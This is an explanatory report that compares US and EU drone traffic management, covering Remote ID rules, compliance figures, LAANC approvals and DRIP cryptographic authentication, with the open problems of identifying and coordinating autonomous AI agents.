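# Lessons from drone traffic management for identifying and coordinating autonomous AI agents

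## What is drone traffic management, and why compare it with governing AI agents?

Unmanned traffic management (UTM) is a set of digital services that keep drones apart at low altitude without air traffic controllers. Official texts call a drone an unmanned aircraft system (UAS). Under UTM, the companies that fly drones plan their own flights, share those plans through software and remain responsible for staying clear of one another. NASA proposed the idea, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, sets the rules. The European Union's counterpart is a legal framework called U-space.

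An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on someone's behalf, such as buying, booking, browsing or changing code. Agents run by different people and companies meet on the same websites and in the same markets, and no controller directs them either. Aviation authorities have spent about a decade working out how to tell who operates each drone, how to keep rival fleets out of each other's way, and how to notice when a flight goes wrong. People who write rules for AI agents now face similar questions with far less experience.

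### Why air traffic control could not take on drones

In conventional air traffic control, a human controller watches a portion of the sky on a screen and tells each pilot in it by radio how to keep clear of the others. This takes a lot of people. The FAA's *Air Traffic By the Numbers* lists 44,360 flights on an average day, 5,500 aircraft in the sky at peak times and more than 14,000 controllers, who work in shifts. That is about two and a half controllers for every aircraft in the air at the busiest times. Even so, the FAA (2026) acknowledged a "longstanding staffing shortage" when it announced a new hiring plan in May.

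The US registry held about 424,000 active commercial drones at the end of 2025, according to the FAA forecast quoted by the trade site Unmanned Airspace. If 1% of them flew at once, controllers would have about 4,200 more aircraft to talk to, equal to about three quarters of today's peak load.

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Concept of Operations* (2018), the agency's first full description of UTM, projected that the national fleet, including hobbyists' drones, would number 3 to 6 million by 2021, and suggested that daily flights could reach the millions. It concluded that existing air traffic management "cannot cost-effectively scale" to serve them. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Concepts and Engineering* (2022) repeated the phrase.

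The forecast turned out too high. In its outlook for 2026 to 2046, the FAA estimates that Americans flew just under 1.6 million recreational drones in 2025, 11% fewer than the year before. Adding the commercial fleet brings the total to about two million. The agency has changed how it counts drones since 2018, but even its highest estimate for 2025 puts the total below 3 million. So the argument based on the number of drones relied partly on growth that has not happened.

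A second argument does not depend on the forecast. UTM covers flights below 400 feet, where much of the air is "uncontrolled", meaning that controllers have no duty to keep aircraft apart. Pilots of crewed aircraft avoid collisions there by looking out of the window and following common rules. A drone has nobody on board to look out, and on a flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the operator on the ground cannot see the drone either. Operators therefore need shared data to avoid collisions, and before UTM nobody had built the means of sharing it. Kopardekar (2014) stated in *Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM)*, the NASA memorandum that set out the project, that the key infrastructure for widespread low-altitude drone flight "does not exist".

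NASA began outlining the concept in 2013. Rios (2016) describes the starting point as the road system, with its lanes, stop signs and traffic lights. Under early plans, private companies would also manage stretches of airspace. In 2015, after a convention that NASA hosted for the drone industry, the FAA objected that managing the airspace was its own job and that companies could only offer support services to drone operators.

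Much of UTM's later design follows from that objection. Several companies serve different customers in the same airspace. A company in sole charge of a district would have known about every drone there, but these companies can see all the traffic only if they share their plans. Officials call this arrangement "federated", which the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* explains as "cooperative, not federal government". Rios (2021), in *System Architecture and Data Transfers*, borrows a fuller definition from systems engineering, in which a central authority looks after standards and the common good while the member organisations keep their own strategies and internal processes. The FAA said it preferred this arrangement because commercial services would cost the government less in equipment and staff, and competition would get them built sooner.

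### One delivery across a city

Suppose a drone is carrying a parcel from a depot to a customer on the other side of a city. Its operator cannot see it for most of the trip, and two other companies are flying drones nearby. UTM and the rules around it serve three purposes.

The first is identification. Throughout the flight, the drone transmits an identifier, its own position and that of its operator or take-off point, so that a police officer on the street can begin to find out who is flying it. This is called Remote ID, and the FAA has fully enforced it since 16 March 2024.

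Before take-off, the operator declares the route as a series of blocks of airspace, each reserved for a stated time, and a service provider checks them against the blocks that other companies have declared. The declared plan is called an operational intent, and removing overlaps in advance is called strategic deconfliction. If another company's drone already has a block over the river at 10:05, the delivery drone leaves later or goes around.

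The remaining job is conformance monitoring, which means checking the flight against the plan. The drone reports its position as it flies. If a gust pushes it out of its declared blocks and it cannot get back, the operator must make sure other airspace users are warned, and the drone must do something predictable, such as follow a preprogrammed return route.

Four parties share this work unequally. In 2018 the FAA listed 24 tasks, from avoiding terrain to negotiating over conflicting plans, and gave one party primary responsibility for each of 21. The operator, meaning the person or company flying the drone, leads on 17, including every kind of separation from other aircraft. Service providers lead on three, which concern the state of the network and access to the airspace. They assist with nearly all the others, including the three tasks with no lead, which concern information on weather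 and hazards. A qualified operator may act as its own service provider. The regulator leads on one task, allocating airspace and defining where drones may not go. It also writes the rules, authorises operators and can demand flight data when it needs to, but it receives none in normal operation.

Manufacturers, who are not on that list, help make drones identifiable. In the United States, they must build Remote ID into most new drones, and owners of older or home-made drones can add a separate transmitter. European law also requires manufacturers to build it in and, as the think tank CEPA explains, to have an independent body verify it before sale.

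The 2018 plan required operators to share flight plans if they flew drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) and outside conventional air traffic control. Sharing was voluntary for crewed aircraft and for drones that stayed within sight. A delivery drone therefore can't rely on shared plans to avoid a helicopter, and needs either human observers or equipment that detects other aircraft.

The United States also still has no general rule for BVLOS drone flights. Operators work under individual waivers and exemptions, and the FAA has begun to accept service providers by letter, after an evaluation that started in early 2023. The permanent rule, Part 108, has a legal deadline of 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule had been at the White House's regulatory review office since July.

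### AI agents and the parallel problem

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. The paper distinguishes them from chatbots, which interact only with their users, and from ordinary software, which does what its code specifies. An agent can work from a vague instruction and interacts directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking website.

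Several AI agents might be using that booking website on a busy afternoon. One, acting for a family, holds four seats while it compares prices elsewhere. Another, run by a ticket reseller, holds forty. A third has misread its instructions and keeps reserving and abandoning the same seat. To the airline, this may look like a surge of eager customers. It cannot tell which visitors are agents, whom they act for, what each is trying to do, or whether the third is malfunctioning or following orders.

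The website has some clues, but Chan and colleagues explain why they are not enough. An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, can change, and several users can share one. If a customer logs in, the site receives an access token that ties the visit to an account, but the token works only for that service. It cannot connect the agent's conduct on the airline's site with its conduct on a hotel's. If the agent has split its task among sub-agents, the token also does not link them to the agent that created them.

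This matters most after something has gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that agents can already make purchases, send emails and execute code, and that anyone investigating harm will need to establish which system acted and on whose authority. It judged the technical schemes for doing so too early in development to tell whether they would work at scale. Methods for coordinating agents are no further along. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which came out of a 2026 workshop, warns that interactions between agents from different developers and operators create risks that current governance frameworks are not equipped to handle. Official work on standards has only recently started. According to Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack*, the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agent standards, including security and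 identity, in February 2026.

Drones are a useful comparison because UTM manages them through registries, message formats and obligations that work regardless of who built the drone, rather than by making each drone fly better. Chan and colleagues argue that AI agents need similar "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with others. They compare training an agent to behave well to training drivers, which doesn't remove the need for traffic lights and roundabouts.

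### Earlier comparisons with aviation

Few people have looked to aviation for models, and those who have did so briefly. Chan and colleagues cite aircraft tail numbers as a precedent for agent IDs (identifiers attached to AI agents), but only in a list with serial numbers on consumer goods, business registrations and web addresses, and they do not discuss how tail numbers work. The software vendor Airia, in *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Need a Traffic Controller*, compares a company's agents to planes at an airport and likens two agents overwriting the same customer record to a mid-air collision. Airia proposes a central controller, which UTM does not have.

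No published work seems to compare AI agents with drone traffic management at length.

Most proposals start from commerce and company law. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an early case for identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require agents that take economically significant actions to register and show credentials, and would require businesses to check them, much as banks check their customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes other schemes modelled on business registration and corporate law. These models deal well with who is responsible for an agent. They offer less on how agents from rival firms might avoid interfering with each other, or on how anyone would notice an agent departing from its task. Drone regulators have the most to offer on these two problems.

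The main dates on both sides are these:

- **April 2014:** NASA publishes Kopardekar's memorandum on UTM.
- **2015:** The FAA insists that it, and no private company, manages low-altitude airspace.
- **May 2018:** The FAA issues its first full description of UTM.
- **March 2024:** Full enforcement of Remote ID begins in the United States.
- **January 2025:** Chan and colleagues propose infrastructure for AI agents, with tail numbers as one precedent for agent IDs.
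- **December 2026:** The FAA's legal deadline for a general BVLOS rule falls due.

### The test for transfer

In the rest of this report, a lesson from drone traffic management counts as transferable to AI agents only if the reason it held for drones also holds for agents. Resemblances between the two are easy to find and prove little. The first step is to check whether a practice worked for drones at all, since a failed one mainly shows what to avoid. The next is to find out why it worked and whether the same cause is present among agents.

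Airia's traffic controller is a good test case. A control tower works because it has authority over every aircraft near the runway and because the traffic is light enough for its staff to handle. A single company has the same authority over its own AI agents, and software might be able to handle the traffic. The lesson fails on the airline's public website, where the agents belong to strangers and nobody has a tower's authority over them. For drones over a city, the FAA had the authority but not enough controllers, so it continued to make the rules and left operators to plan the flights.

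The comparison with tail numbers is harder to judge. A tail number works because an aircraft is a single durable object that can carry the same mark for years while a registry records its owner. The agent ID that Chan and colleagues propose would belong to an agent instance, meaning a model running for one user with its own history and tools. A single model can run as many instances at once, and an instance may last only for one task. A registry that works well for aircraft could therefore be wrong for agent instances, unless it records the person or company behind the agent.

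## What does the US Remote ID rule require, and did operators comply?

Drones carry registration marks, but these are usually too small to read from the ground, and the person flying the drone may be several streets away. Remote ID identifies a drone by radio. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) added the requirement to the federal aviation regulations as Part 89, which covers nearly every drone heavier than about half a pound. By April 2025, a year after full enforcement began, half of the country's commercial drone registrations and fewer than a third of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment.

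The FAA made its case for the rule in its 2019 proposal, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. One of its examples is a drone that spectators saw over a Major League Baseball game in April 2019. Police needed up to a day to identify the operator, even with a city-owned detection system. The drone's flight log then showed that the operator had earlier flown over a World Series game at the same stadium. The FAA argued that Remote ID would probably have led police to the operator much sooner.

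It made a similar claim about the drone sightings that disrupted London's Gatwick Airport for more than 30 hours in December 2018. The argument is weaker in that case because Remote ID is better suited to catching careless operators. Someone who means to close an airport has every reason to disable the transmitter or build a drone without one.

### What a drone has to transmit

A drone with built-in Remote ID sends a message at least once a second from take-off to shutdown. The message gives an identifier, the time, the drone's position, altitude and velocity, and whether the drone is in an emergency. It also gives the position and altitude of the control station, which in practice is the location of the person holding the controller.

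The FAA also set limits on error. Both reported positions must be within 100 feet of the true position, with 95% probability. The drone's altitude must be accurate to within 150 feet and the control station's to within 15, which is close enough to suggest roughly which floor of a building the operator is on. The position data must be no more than a second old when the drone sends it.

The identifier is either the drone's serial number or a "session ID", a substitute that gives the operator more privacy. The message leaves out the owner's name because anyone nearby can receive it. The FAA instead keeps names in its registry, where it can look up the owner from the identifier. Drones transmit in a published format on unlicensed frequencies, usually by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and a suitable phone can pick up the signal without an internet connection.

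Crewed aircraft already broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B, but the FAA banned drones from using it for Remote ID. The agency feared that so many extra signals would saturate the frequencies and prevent ground receivers from detecting aircraft. ADS-B also has poor coverage at low altitude, and it doesn't transmit the location of a control station, because the pilot of a crewed aircraft is on board.

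The European Union adopted similar rules in 2019 for what it calls direct remote identification. A drone broadcasts much the same data, plus its operator's registration number, which the operator uploads to the drone. That number refers directly to a registered person or company, whereas an American broadcast identifies a piece of equipment, which must be looked up in the registry to find the person.

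### Three ways to comply

An operator can fly a drone with built-in Remote ID or attach a separate transmitter, which the rule calls a broadcast module. A drone with neither may fly only within an FAA-recognised identification area, such as a model-aircraft club's field, and its operator must stay inside the boundary too. Recognised flying organisations and educational institutions can apply to establish these areas, and each approval lasts four years.

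A module is a cheaper substitute for built-in equipment, and the two differ in what they transmit and in what the operator may do:

| | Built-in equipment | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number or a session ID | Module's serial number |
| Location of the person | Control station, updated during the flight | Take-off point |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |
| Flight beyond the operator's sight | Possible, if other rules allow it | Forbidden |
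| Equipment fails before take-off | Drone cannot take off | Module alerts the operator |

Most of these differences exist because the module is a separate device. It can measure where it took off without any connection to the drone, but it cannot determine where the controller is. The FAA accepted the take-off point as a substitute because a person who has to keep the drone in sight will probably stay near where they launched it. To report emergency status, the module would have had to detect failures in many different drone models, and the FAA judged that too difficult to require.

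The FAA tied Remote ID to registration, so recreational drones of 0.55 pounds or less are exempt, as are those of the armed forces. Commercial drones of any weight must be registered and therefore need Remote ID. Commenters asked for many more exemptions, including for all recreational flyers, farms and schools. The FAA rejected these requests. It had argued in 2019 that the system becomes more useful as more drones take part.

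### What makers must do and what operators must do

Before selling a drone, its maker must build it to a technical method that the FAA has accepted, give it a serial number in a standard format, label it, and file a declaration of compliance listing the serial numbers it covers. Anyone may propose a technical method, and the FAA encouraged industry standards bodies to do so. Makers must also arrange regular independent audits and admit FAA inspectors on request. If they learn of a defect that makes a drone noncompliant, they must report it to the FAA and the public within 15 days.

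The FAA enforces much of the rule through two design requirements. The drone must resist tampering with its Remote ID, and it must test the Remote ID equipment before every flight and not take off if the equipment isn't working.

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the operator's duties in *Operating Requirement*, which was still in place in August 2026. An operator must choose a drone whose serial number appears on an accepted declaration, enter that number in the drone's registration, keep the equipment on, and land as soon as practicable if the broadcast stops. An operator using a module must also check that it works before each flight and keep the drone in view.

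A new drone broadcasts when it flies even if its owner has never heard of Part 89, and the owner misses only the registration entry. The owner of an older drone has to know about the rule and then buy, attach, register and check a module, but the drone will still fly if they do none of this.

### Why the FAA proposed two channels and kept one

The FAA's first plan was more ambitious. In 2017 an advisory committee considered whether drones should broadcast their data to anyone in range or send it over the internet to a database. The committee could not agree, and in 2019 the FAA proposed requiring most drones to do both. They would broadcast the data and, whenever the internet was available at take-off, also send it to a service provider under contract with the agency. Drones that could not fly more than 400 feet from their controllers would use only the internet.

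Internet and broadcast identification each made up for a weakness in the other. Mobile phone networks already covered much of the country, so officials could have tracked drones over the internet without installing receivers. But where there was no phone signal, a person on the ground could identify a drone only if it also broadcast its identity. The FAA also wanted the internet connection for UTM, because it expected the network of service providers to become a foundation for technology that would allow more advanced flights.

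The FAA had a working model in the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), an automated system through which private companies handle requests to fly near airports. The government pays the companies nothing, and they profit by selling other services to the same customers.

Under the proposal, a drone that had internet access but could not reach any service provider would be unable to take off. If all the providers failed at once, drones across the country would be grounded wherever they had internet access. The FAA called this "extremely unlikely" and asked for suggestions.

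The FAA received about 53,000 comments on the proposal as a whole, many of them from recreational flyers. Rural operators pointed out that the safest places to fly, with few people below and little other air traffic, often have no internet. Others objected to the cost. The agency had assumed a service provider would charge about $2.50 a month, but several commenters said a mobile data plan for a drone would add $30 to $70 a month, and one drone company estimated $360 to $500 a month in extra mobile charges.

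The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the benefits did not justify the costs and the loss of privacy. Businesses worried that competitors might learn where their drones flew. An emergency management office in Medina County warned that a cyberattack on the service providers could ground hundreds or thousands of drones, including those doing public safety work.

The internet connection also had defenders, including telecoms companies that stood to carry the traffic. AT&T and Qualcomm argued that it would be more secure than unlicensed radio and could verify which device was transmitting. AirMap, a drone software company, responded to the privacy objection by arguing that the internet connection was more private than broadcast, because a service provider can show the police more than it shows the public, while anyone with a receiver can collect everything in a broadcast.

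This is a good argument, and the FAA didn't really rebut it. The FAA replied that the public should always be able to receive the data, and it refused to let operators choose between the two channels for the same reason.

An attempt to build the network seems to have strongly influenced the decision. Early in 2020 the FAA brought together a group of prospective service providers, who ran into problems that the agency admitted it "had not foreseen or accounted for". One problem was that somebody had to write specifications for exchanging data with drones that manufacturers had not yet designed. Some police agencies also said they could manage with broadcast for the time being.

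The FAA concluded that broadcast was cheaper and simpler than network identification, and less likely to fail everywhere at once. Broadcast was also enough for the flights that the rules then allowed, nearly all of which were within the operator's sight. The agency presented the decision as provisional and left companies free to build their own networks. The European Union later made network identification part of U-space.

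Requiring only broadcast Remote ID, and allowing operators to use a module, cut the rule's estimated net cost over ten years by about 60%, from $582 million to $227 million. The FAA expected that cost to fall on makers, owners and operators, the organisations that run identification areas, and the agency itself. It did not list police forces and airports, although they need receivers under a broadcast system. An internet connection would have let an official view flights across a whole city from a desk, whereas broadcasts can be picked up only by a receiver within range of the drone.

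### Two missed deadlines

The rule gave makers until 16 September 2022 to comply and operators until 16 September 2023, but both deadlines slipped. The FAA first gave makers another three months by changing its enforcement policy, not the regulation. The regulation therefore still has the September date, while the trade publication AIN gives the makers' deadline as 16 December 2022.

On 12 September 2023, four days before operators had to comply, the FAA delayed enforcement a second time, until 16 March 2024. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA, attributes the delay to the agency's backlog of applications for identification areas and a shortage of modules. Both problems affected people whose drones lacked built-in equipment. Ryan Wallace and the other researchers suspected that the delay would lead operators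 to wait even longer to equip their drones, since they would face no consequences for waiting.

In all, three years and two months passed between publication and full enforcement.

### How many registrations list Remote ID

ASSURE obtained the registration figures from the FAA in April 2025. Of the 415,095 commercial registrations, 207,665 (50.03%) listed Remote ID equipment, as did 139,166 (30.51%) of the 456,169 recreational registrations.

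The first percentage is roughly a share of drones, and the second is closer to a share of owners. Commercial operators register each drone separately, but a recreational owner can register once and fly several drones under the same number. In 2019, the FAA proposed ending the shared number for recreational owners, but it later kept it.

Neither figure is a compliance rate. A registration without Remote ID may be for a drone that its owner has crashed or no longer flies. It may belong to a club member who flies only within an identification area and so complies without any Remote ID equipment. It may also be for a drone that does broadcast but whose owner never updated the registration, which is a minor breach of the rule. A Remote ID entry in the registry shows only that someone supplied a serial number, not that the drone was broadcasting on any given day.

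Even so, the numbers are low enough to weaken one of the FAA's main arguments for Remote ID, that it would help police tell law-abiding operators from possible threats. A missing signal is a reason to look more closely at a drone only if almost all harmless operators broadcast. If a large share of ordinary owners don't, an officer learns very little from a missing signal.

The figures also suggest that most compliance came from built-in equipment. Of the commercial registrations that list Remote ID, 81% list built-in equipment and 19%, or about 39,000, list modules. About 246,000 commercial registrations don't list built-in equipment, and about one in six of those list a module. Some of the rest may be for drones with built-in equipment that nobody entered, so the true uptake of modules among people who needed one could be higher, but it would have to be much higher to count as a success.

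### What the ASSURE sensors detected

Registration data can't establish who actually broadcasts, so the ASSURE team also monitored Remote ID signals directly. From November 2023 to November 2024, it ran seven receivers at five sites, four in Indiana (Indianapolis, Fishers, Columbus and Terre Haute) and one in Daytona Beach, Florida. The team had wanted to work at large hub airports, but access restrictions and legal approvals prevented this. It used the sites available to it and warned against generalising from them.

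Remote ID messages don't mark where one flight ends and the next begins, so the team counted a new flight when the same drone reappeared after a gap of at least 20 minutes. This gave about 6,300 flights. The team also reported 3,216 drones, but that figure counts a drone again for every month in which it appeared. The number of distinct drones was 1,488.

The monthly total rose from 24 drones in December 2023 to 436 in August 2024. The team installed and ran its sensors at different times, and people fly more in summer, so the rise may not reflect growing compliance, even though enforcement began in between.

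Two thirds of the messages came from within a mile of the receiver, and more than half from within half a mile. Each further mile added only about 5%. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers, estimated their range at about 3 nautical miles in cities and suburbs and 7 in the countryside.

The researchers did not fly a test drone at known distances, so their figures reflect both how far the signal carries and where people were flying. The ring between one and two miles from a receiver has three times the area of the circle inside it. If drones had been spread evenly and the signal had carried well, most of the messages from within two miles should have come from that ring, but only a small fraction did. Some of the drop must reflect people flying near the receivers, but a good part of it is probably lost signal.

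That makes coverage expensive. A receiver with a reliable range of one mile covers about three square miles, so a 300-square-mile city would need around a hundred. A three-mile range would reduce that to about a dozen, before allowing for tall buildings and overlap. Nobody runs a combined national network of receivers, and ASSURE found that this makes it harder to hold operators accountable or assess risks during flights.

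Most flights took place in daylight and calm weather. They typically lasted less than 35 minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to intervene. Some went above the general 400-foot limit, and activity was high near airports and heliports. One drone hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis, and the team plotted its flight from the Remote ID data.

Some of the high flights may have been legal, since the researchers couldn't tell who held a waiver. On any that were illegal, the operators broadcast their own location while breaking the altitude limit. Perhaps they didn't know about the limit or didn't expect anyone to be listening.

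These results don't measure compliance with Remote ID, because the receivers could detect only drones that were transmitting. The same problem affects some of the study's other findings. For example, the team reported that people preferred newer models, but newer models are also the most likely to have Remote ID built in. To find the share of drones that comply, researchers would need a second kind of sensor, such as radar or cameras, to count every drone over the same area. Even a radar count would be incomplete, because radar has trouble detecting small, slow objects near the ground.

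ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* summarises the first year of an ongoing follow-on project, from November 2024 to December 2025. The team added sensors that pick up ADS-B as well as Remote ID, so they can show drones and crewed aircraft coming close to each other. The preliminary findings are mostly reassuring, as typical flights were low, slow, short and close to the operator, usually over thinly populated areas.

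However, a significant share exceeded the altitudes on the FAA's facility maps, which show how high the agency may authorise drones to fly near an airport without further safety analysis. The summary has no newer count of registrations with Remote ID. ADS-B receivers cannot detect a drone that isn't broadcasting.

### One lawyer's check of the registry

Jonathan Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, published the most discouraging figures on the Rupprecht Law website. In December 2025 he examined the FAA's registry for conventional aircraft, which also holds drones of 55 pounds or more and smaller ones whose owners choose to register them there. He looked at DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos, four makers of crop-spraying drones whose products he deals with every day.

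The first four characters of a Remote ID serial number identify the manufacturer, so Rupprecht compared the start of each registered number with the codes on the FAA's list of accepted declarations. Of 7,459 aircraft, 4,630 had numbers that did not match their maker's code for built-in equipment. Of those, 18 matched the code of a company that makes modules, which left 4,612 aircraft, or 62% of the total, that appeared not to comply.

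Rupprecht's page is inconsistent about these subtotals. It gives the number without built-in equipment as 4,630 in one place and 4,757 in another, and once describes the 18 as part of the 4,612. The percentages match the figures above, so 4,757 is probably left over from an earlier calculation. Rupprecht published his spreadsheet and asked readers to check it.

Rupprecht thinks many mismatches occur because owners enter the airframe's serial number instead of the Remote ID number. If so, some of the 4,612 drones may be broadcasting normally, but with a number that isn't linked to anyone in the registry. That still defeats much of the purpose, since police need the link to find the owner, but correcting the registration would fix it. Other aircraft on the list have no Remote ID equipment at all. EA Vision had no accepted declaration for any of its drones, so all of them count as lacking built-in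 Remote ID, regardless of what their owners did. The analysis can't distinguish drones that lack equipment from those that were registered with the wrong number.

Rupprecht blames makers who sell non-compliant drones and leave compliance to their customers. He concludes that "pushing compliance onto the operator results in less than 1% compliance". This is too strong as a general rule. In the FAA's figures for commercial drones of all kinds, about one in six registrations without built-in equipment listed a module, compared with about one in 260 in his sample. Compliance may be unusually low among heavy agricultural drones. Still, in both sources most registrations without built-in equipment listed no module, which supports his proposal that the FAA refuse to approve a model for exempted commercial work until its maker has an accepted declaration. One official would then check each model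 once, instead of leaving thousands of farmers to check it themselves.

Similarly, the proposed Part 108 rule for flights beyond visual line of sight would require built-in Remote ID and would not accept a module, according to Rupprecht.

### Permission to fly near airports

Like Remote ID, LAANC depends on operators to take action. An operator can use an app to request approval to fly in controlled airspace near an airport, and often gets it within moments. In an earlier study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, where Wallace works, only 19 of 271 detected flights (7%) matched an approval.

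This is a count of flights, so it comes closer to measuring behaviour than a registry does. It is a compliance rate only if all 271 flights needed a LAANC approval and none had another kind of permission, such as authorisation directly from the FAA, which would not show up as a match. ASSURE found a similar gap between approvals and detected flights in its own data, and suggested that an unexpectedly large number of operators may hold other authorisations, or that some may be flying without any. Every drone detected in that study was broadcasting Remote ID, so the gap appeared even among operators who were following at least one rule.

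LAANC requires a request for each flight and a module has to be added to each drone, while built-in Remote ID takes the operator almost no effort. Recorded compliance was low for both of the operator's tasks. Approvals matched 7% of flights, and modules appeared on about one in six of the commercial registrations without built-in equipment and on far fewer in Rupprecht's sample. These figures cover different groups and count different things, so we can't conclude from them that effort is the cause. The type of drone may matter as much, since buyers of new models get Remote ID whether they want it or not, while many owners of old ones have stopped flying.

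## Can a drone's broadcast be trusted and traced to a person?

To hold someone responsible for a drone flight, police need a genuine Remote ID message and a way to trace its identifier to a person. The US system was weak on both counts when full enforcement began in March 2024. The FAA does not require drones to sign their messages cryptographically, so a receiver can't tell a genuine message from a fake one. An officer who wanted the owner's name had to ask a federal agent and often wait a day or two.

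### Why a receiver cannot detect a false message

The FAA requires manufacturers to protect a drone's Remote ID equipment against tampering, but this doesn't stop another device from sending a false message. Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz explain in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification*, a 2024 internet standard, that senders can claim anything the message format allows. The receiver has no standard way to confirm that a message came from the drone whose identifier it carries, or from a drone at all.

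A false broadcast could send police looking for a drone that doesn't exist, or throw suspicion on an innocent owner whose identifier someone has copied. Veara (2025), in *TBRD*, adds that false messages could disrupt coordination between drones if operators come to use Remote ID for that. Studies such as ASSURE's, which count drones by their broadcasts, also have to assume the messages are true.

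Most of the industry uses a message format published by the standards body ASTM. The format reserves space for a signature but does not fully define one, and ASTM's method of checking signatures relies heavily on an internet connection, although the broadcast system is meant to work without one. Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues (2022), in *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Requirements and Terminology*, conclude that even the identifier may be "merely an unsubstantiated claim".

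An unsigned Remote ID message still has some value as supporting evidence. In *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), a paper on securing devices that switch between radio networks, confidence in a drone's identity rises slightly if the position in its broadcast matches one from an authenticated source. The paper therefore gives Remote ID a low weight and does not accept it as a substitute for authentication.

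Regulators could ask for more. Japan already requires drones to authenticate their broadcasts, using a scheme of its own.

### An identifier made from a key

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to solve this problem. The group developed the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP), which adds signatures to the existing broadcasts.

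DRIP relies on pairs of cryptographic keys. The drone signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. To link each public key to its drone, DRIP calculates the drone's identifier from the key.

Moskowitz, Card and colleagues (2023), in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) for Unmanned Aircraft System Remote ID (UAS RID)*, define the identifier as a 128-bit number with five parts:

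| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 28 bits | Marks the number as a drone identifier |
| Upper registry | 14 bits | Names an authority such as the FAA |
| Lower registry | 14 bits | Names an organisation under that authority, such as a service provider |
| Algorithm code | 8 bits | Shows which signature and hashing methods apply |
| Hash | 64 bits | Ties the number to the drone's public key |

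A hash is a short fingerprint of a longer piece of data. Here it is calculated from the public key and the other parts of the identifier, so changing the registry number, for example, would change the hash. To pass off a different key as the drone's, someone would have to find one that produced the same 64 bits, which would take about 2^64 attempts on average. At a billion attempts a second, that is nearly 600 years. A thousand times as much computing power would cut it to about seven months, which may be why Moskowitz and colleagues warn that 64 bits may be the shortest acceptable length.

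A matching hash doesn't show that anyone has registered the drone, since people can generate as many keys as they like. DRIP therefore uses a hierarchy of registries, in which each registry vouches for the keys one level down by signing a statement called an endorsement. In *DRIP Entity Tags (DETs) in the Domain Name System* (December 2025), Wiethuechter and Reid place this hierarchy in the internet's existing directory of names and addresses. They set aside four upper-registry numbers for each country and let its aviation authority decide who may run a registry and on what terms.

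The directory holds public keys and endorsements, which anyone may read. Owners' names and contact details stay in separate databases with access controls. A neighbour could therefore check that a drone was registered without learning who owned it.

### Checking one message without the internet

Suppose a police officer sees a drone over an outdoor concert in a valley with no phone signal. The officer's phone can receive Remote ID and already holds the public key for the top of the DRIP hierarchy. The check then has five steps:

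1. The drone broadcasts three endorsements. The top of the hierarchy vouches for the upper registry's key, the upper registry for the lower registry's, and the lower registry for the drone's.
2. The phone checks them in that order. Each endorsement supplies the key needed to check the next one.
3. The phone calculates a hash from the drone's public key and compares it with the hash in the identifier.
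4. The drone signs a fresh report of its position, speed and the time, and the phone checks the signature with the drone's public key.
5. The officer looks up to see whether a drone is where the report places it.

After the third step, the officer knows only that a drone with this identifier is registered. Endorsements are public, so anyone could record and resend them. A valid signature on a fresh report shows that someone with the private key produced it, and the officer connects that report to the drone overhead by observing the drone. If the reported position doesn't match the observed one, Wiethuechter and colleagues require the phone or its user to reject the report as if the signature had failed. Reports also carry an expiry time, which the standard suggests setting about two minutes after signing, so an old report soon becomes useless.

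The drone must send the two registry endorsements at least every five minutes, its own endorsement every minute and a signed report every five seconds. An officer whose phone starts with only the top key may therefore wait up to five minutes for the full chain, or longer if the phone misses a message, which is a long time when most flights last less than 35 minutes. If the phone has already stored the registries' keys, the wait is little more than a minute.

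Even when a check succeeds, the registered operator may have signed a false statement, and the authors acknowledge that DRIP cannot address whether the content is true. The value of a signature also depends on how well the registry vets the people it registers. The standard suggests that apps mark a verified drone in green and reserve blue for drones whose registries vet registrants and are trusted by the phone's owner. A drone from a registry that accepts anyone could therefore still appear in green.

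### The cost of signing, and who has adopted it

Drones have little radio capacity to spare. The older form of Bluetooth that they must support carries 25 bytes of data at a time, and a DRIP signature alone takes 64. In an example from the standard, a drone broadcasts eight ordinary messages, each of which fits in a single radio frame. The lower registry's endorsement adds eight frames. Repeating the messages in signed form adds another 20. DRIP also lets the drone instead sign a list of the hashes of messages it has already sent, which adds nine.

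Veara proposes a lighter design based on an existing protocol called TESLA. The drone attaches a code to each message, calculated with a secret key that it reveals shortly afterwards. A receiver stores the message until the key arrives, then checks the code. Anyone can forge a code once the key is public, but by then the receiver no longer accepts messages under that key. Compared with digital signatures, the design halves the extra data and cuts computation time by a factor of 100. The receiver has to wait briefly for the key and keep its clock roughly synchronized with the drone's.

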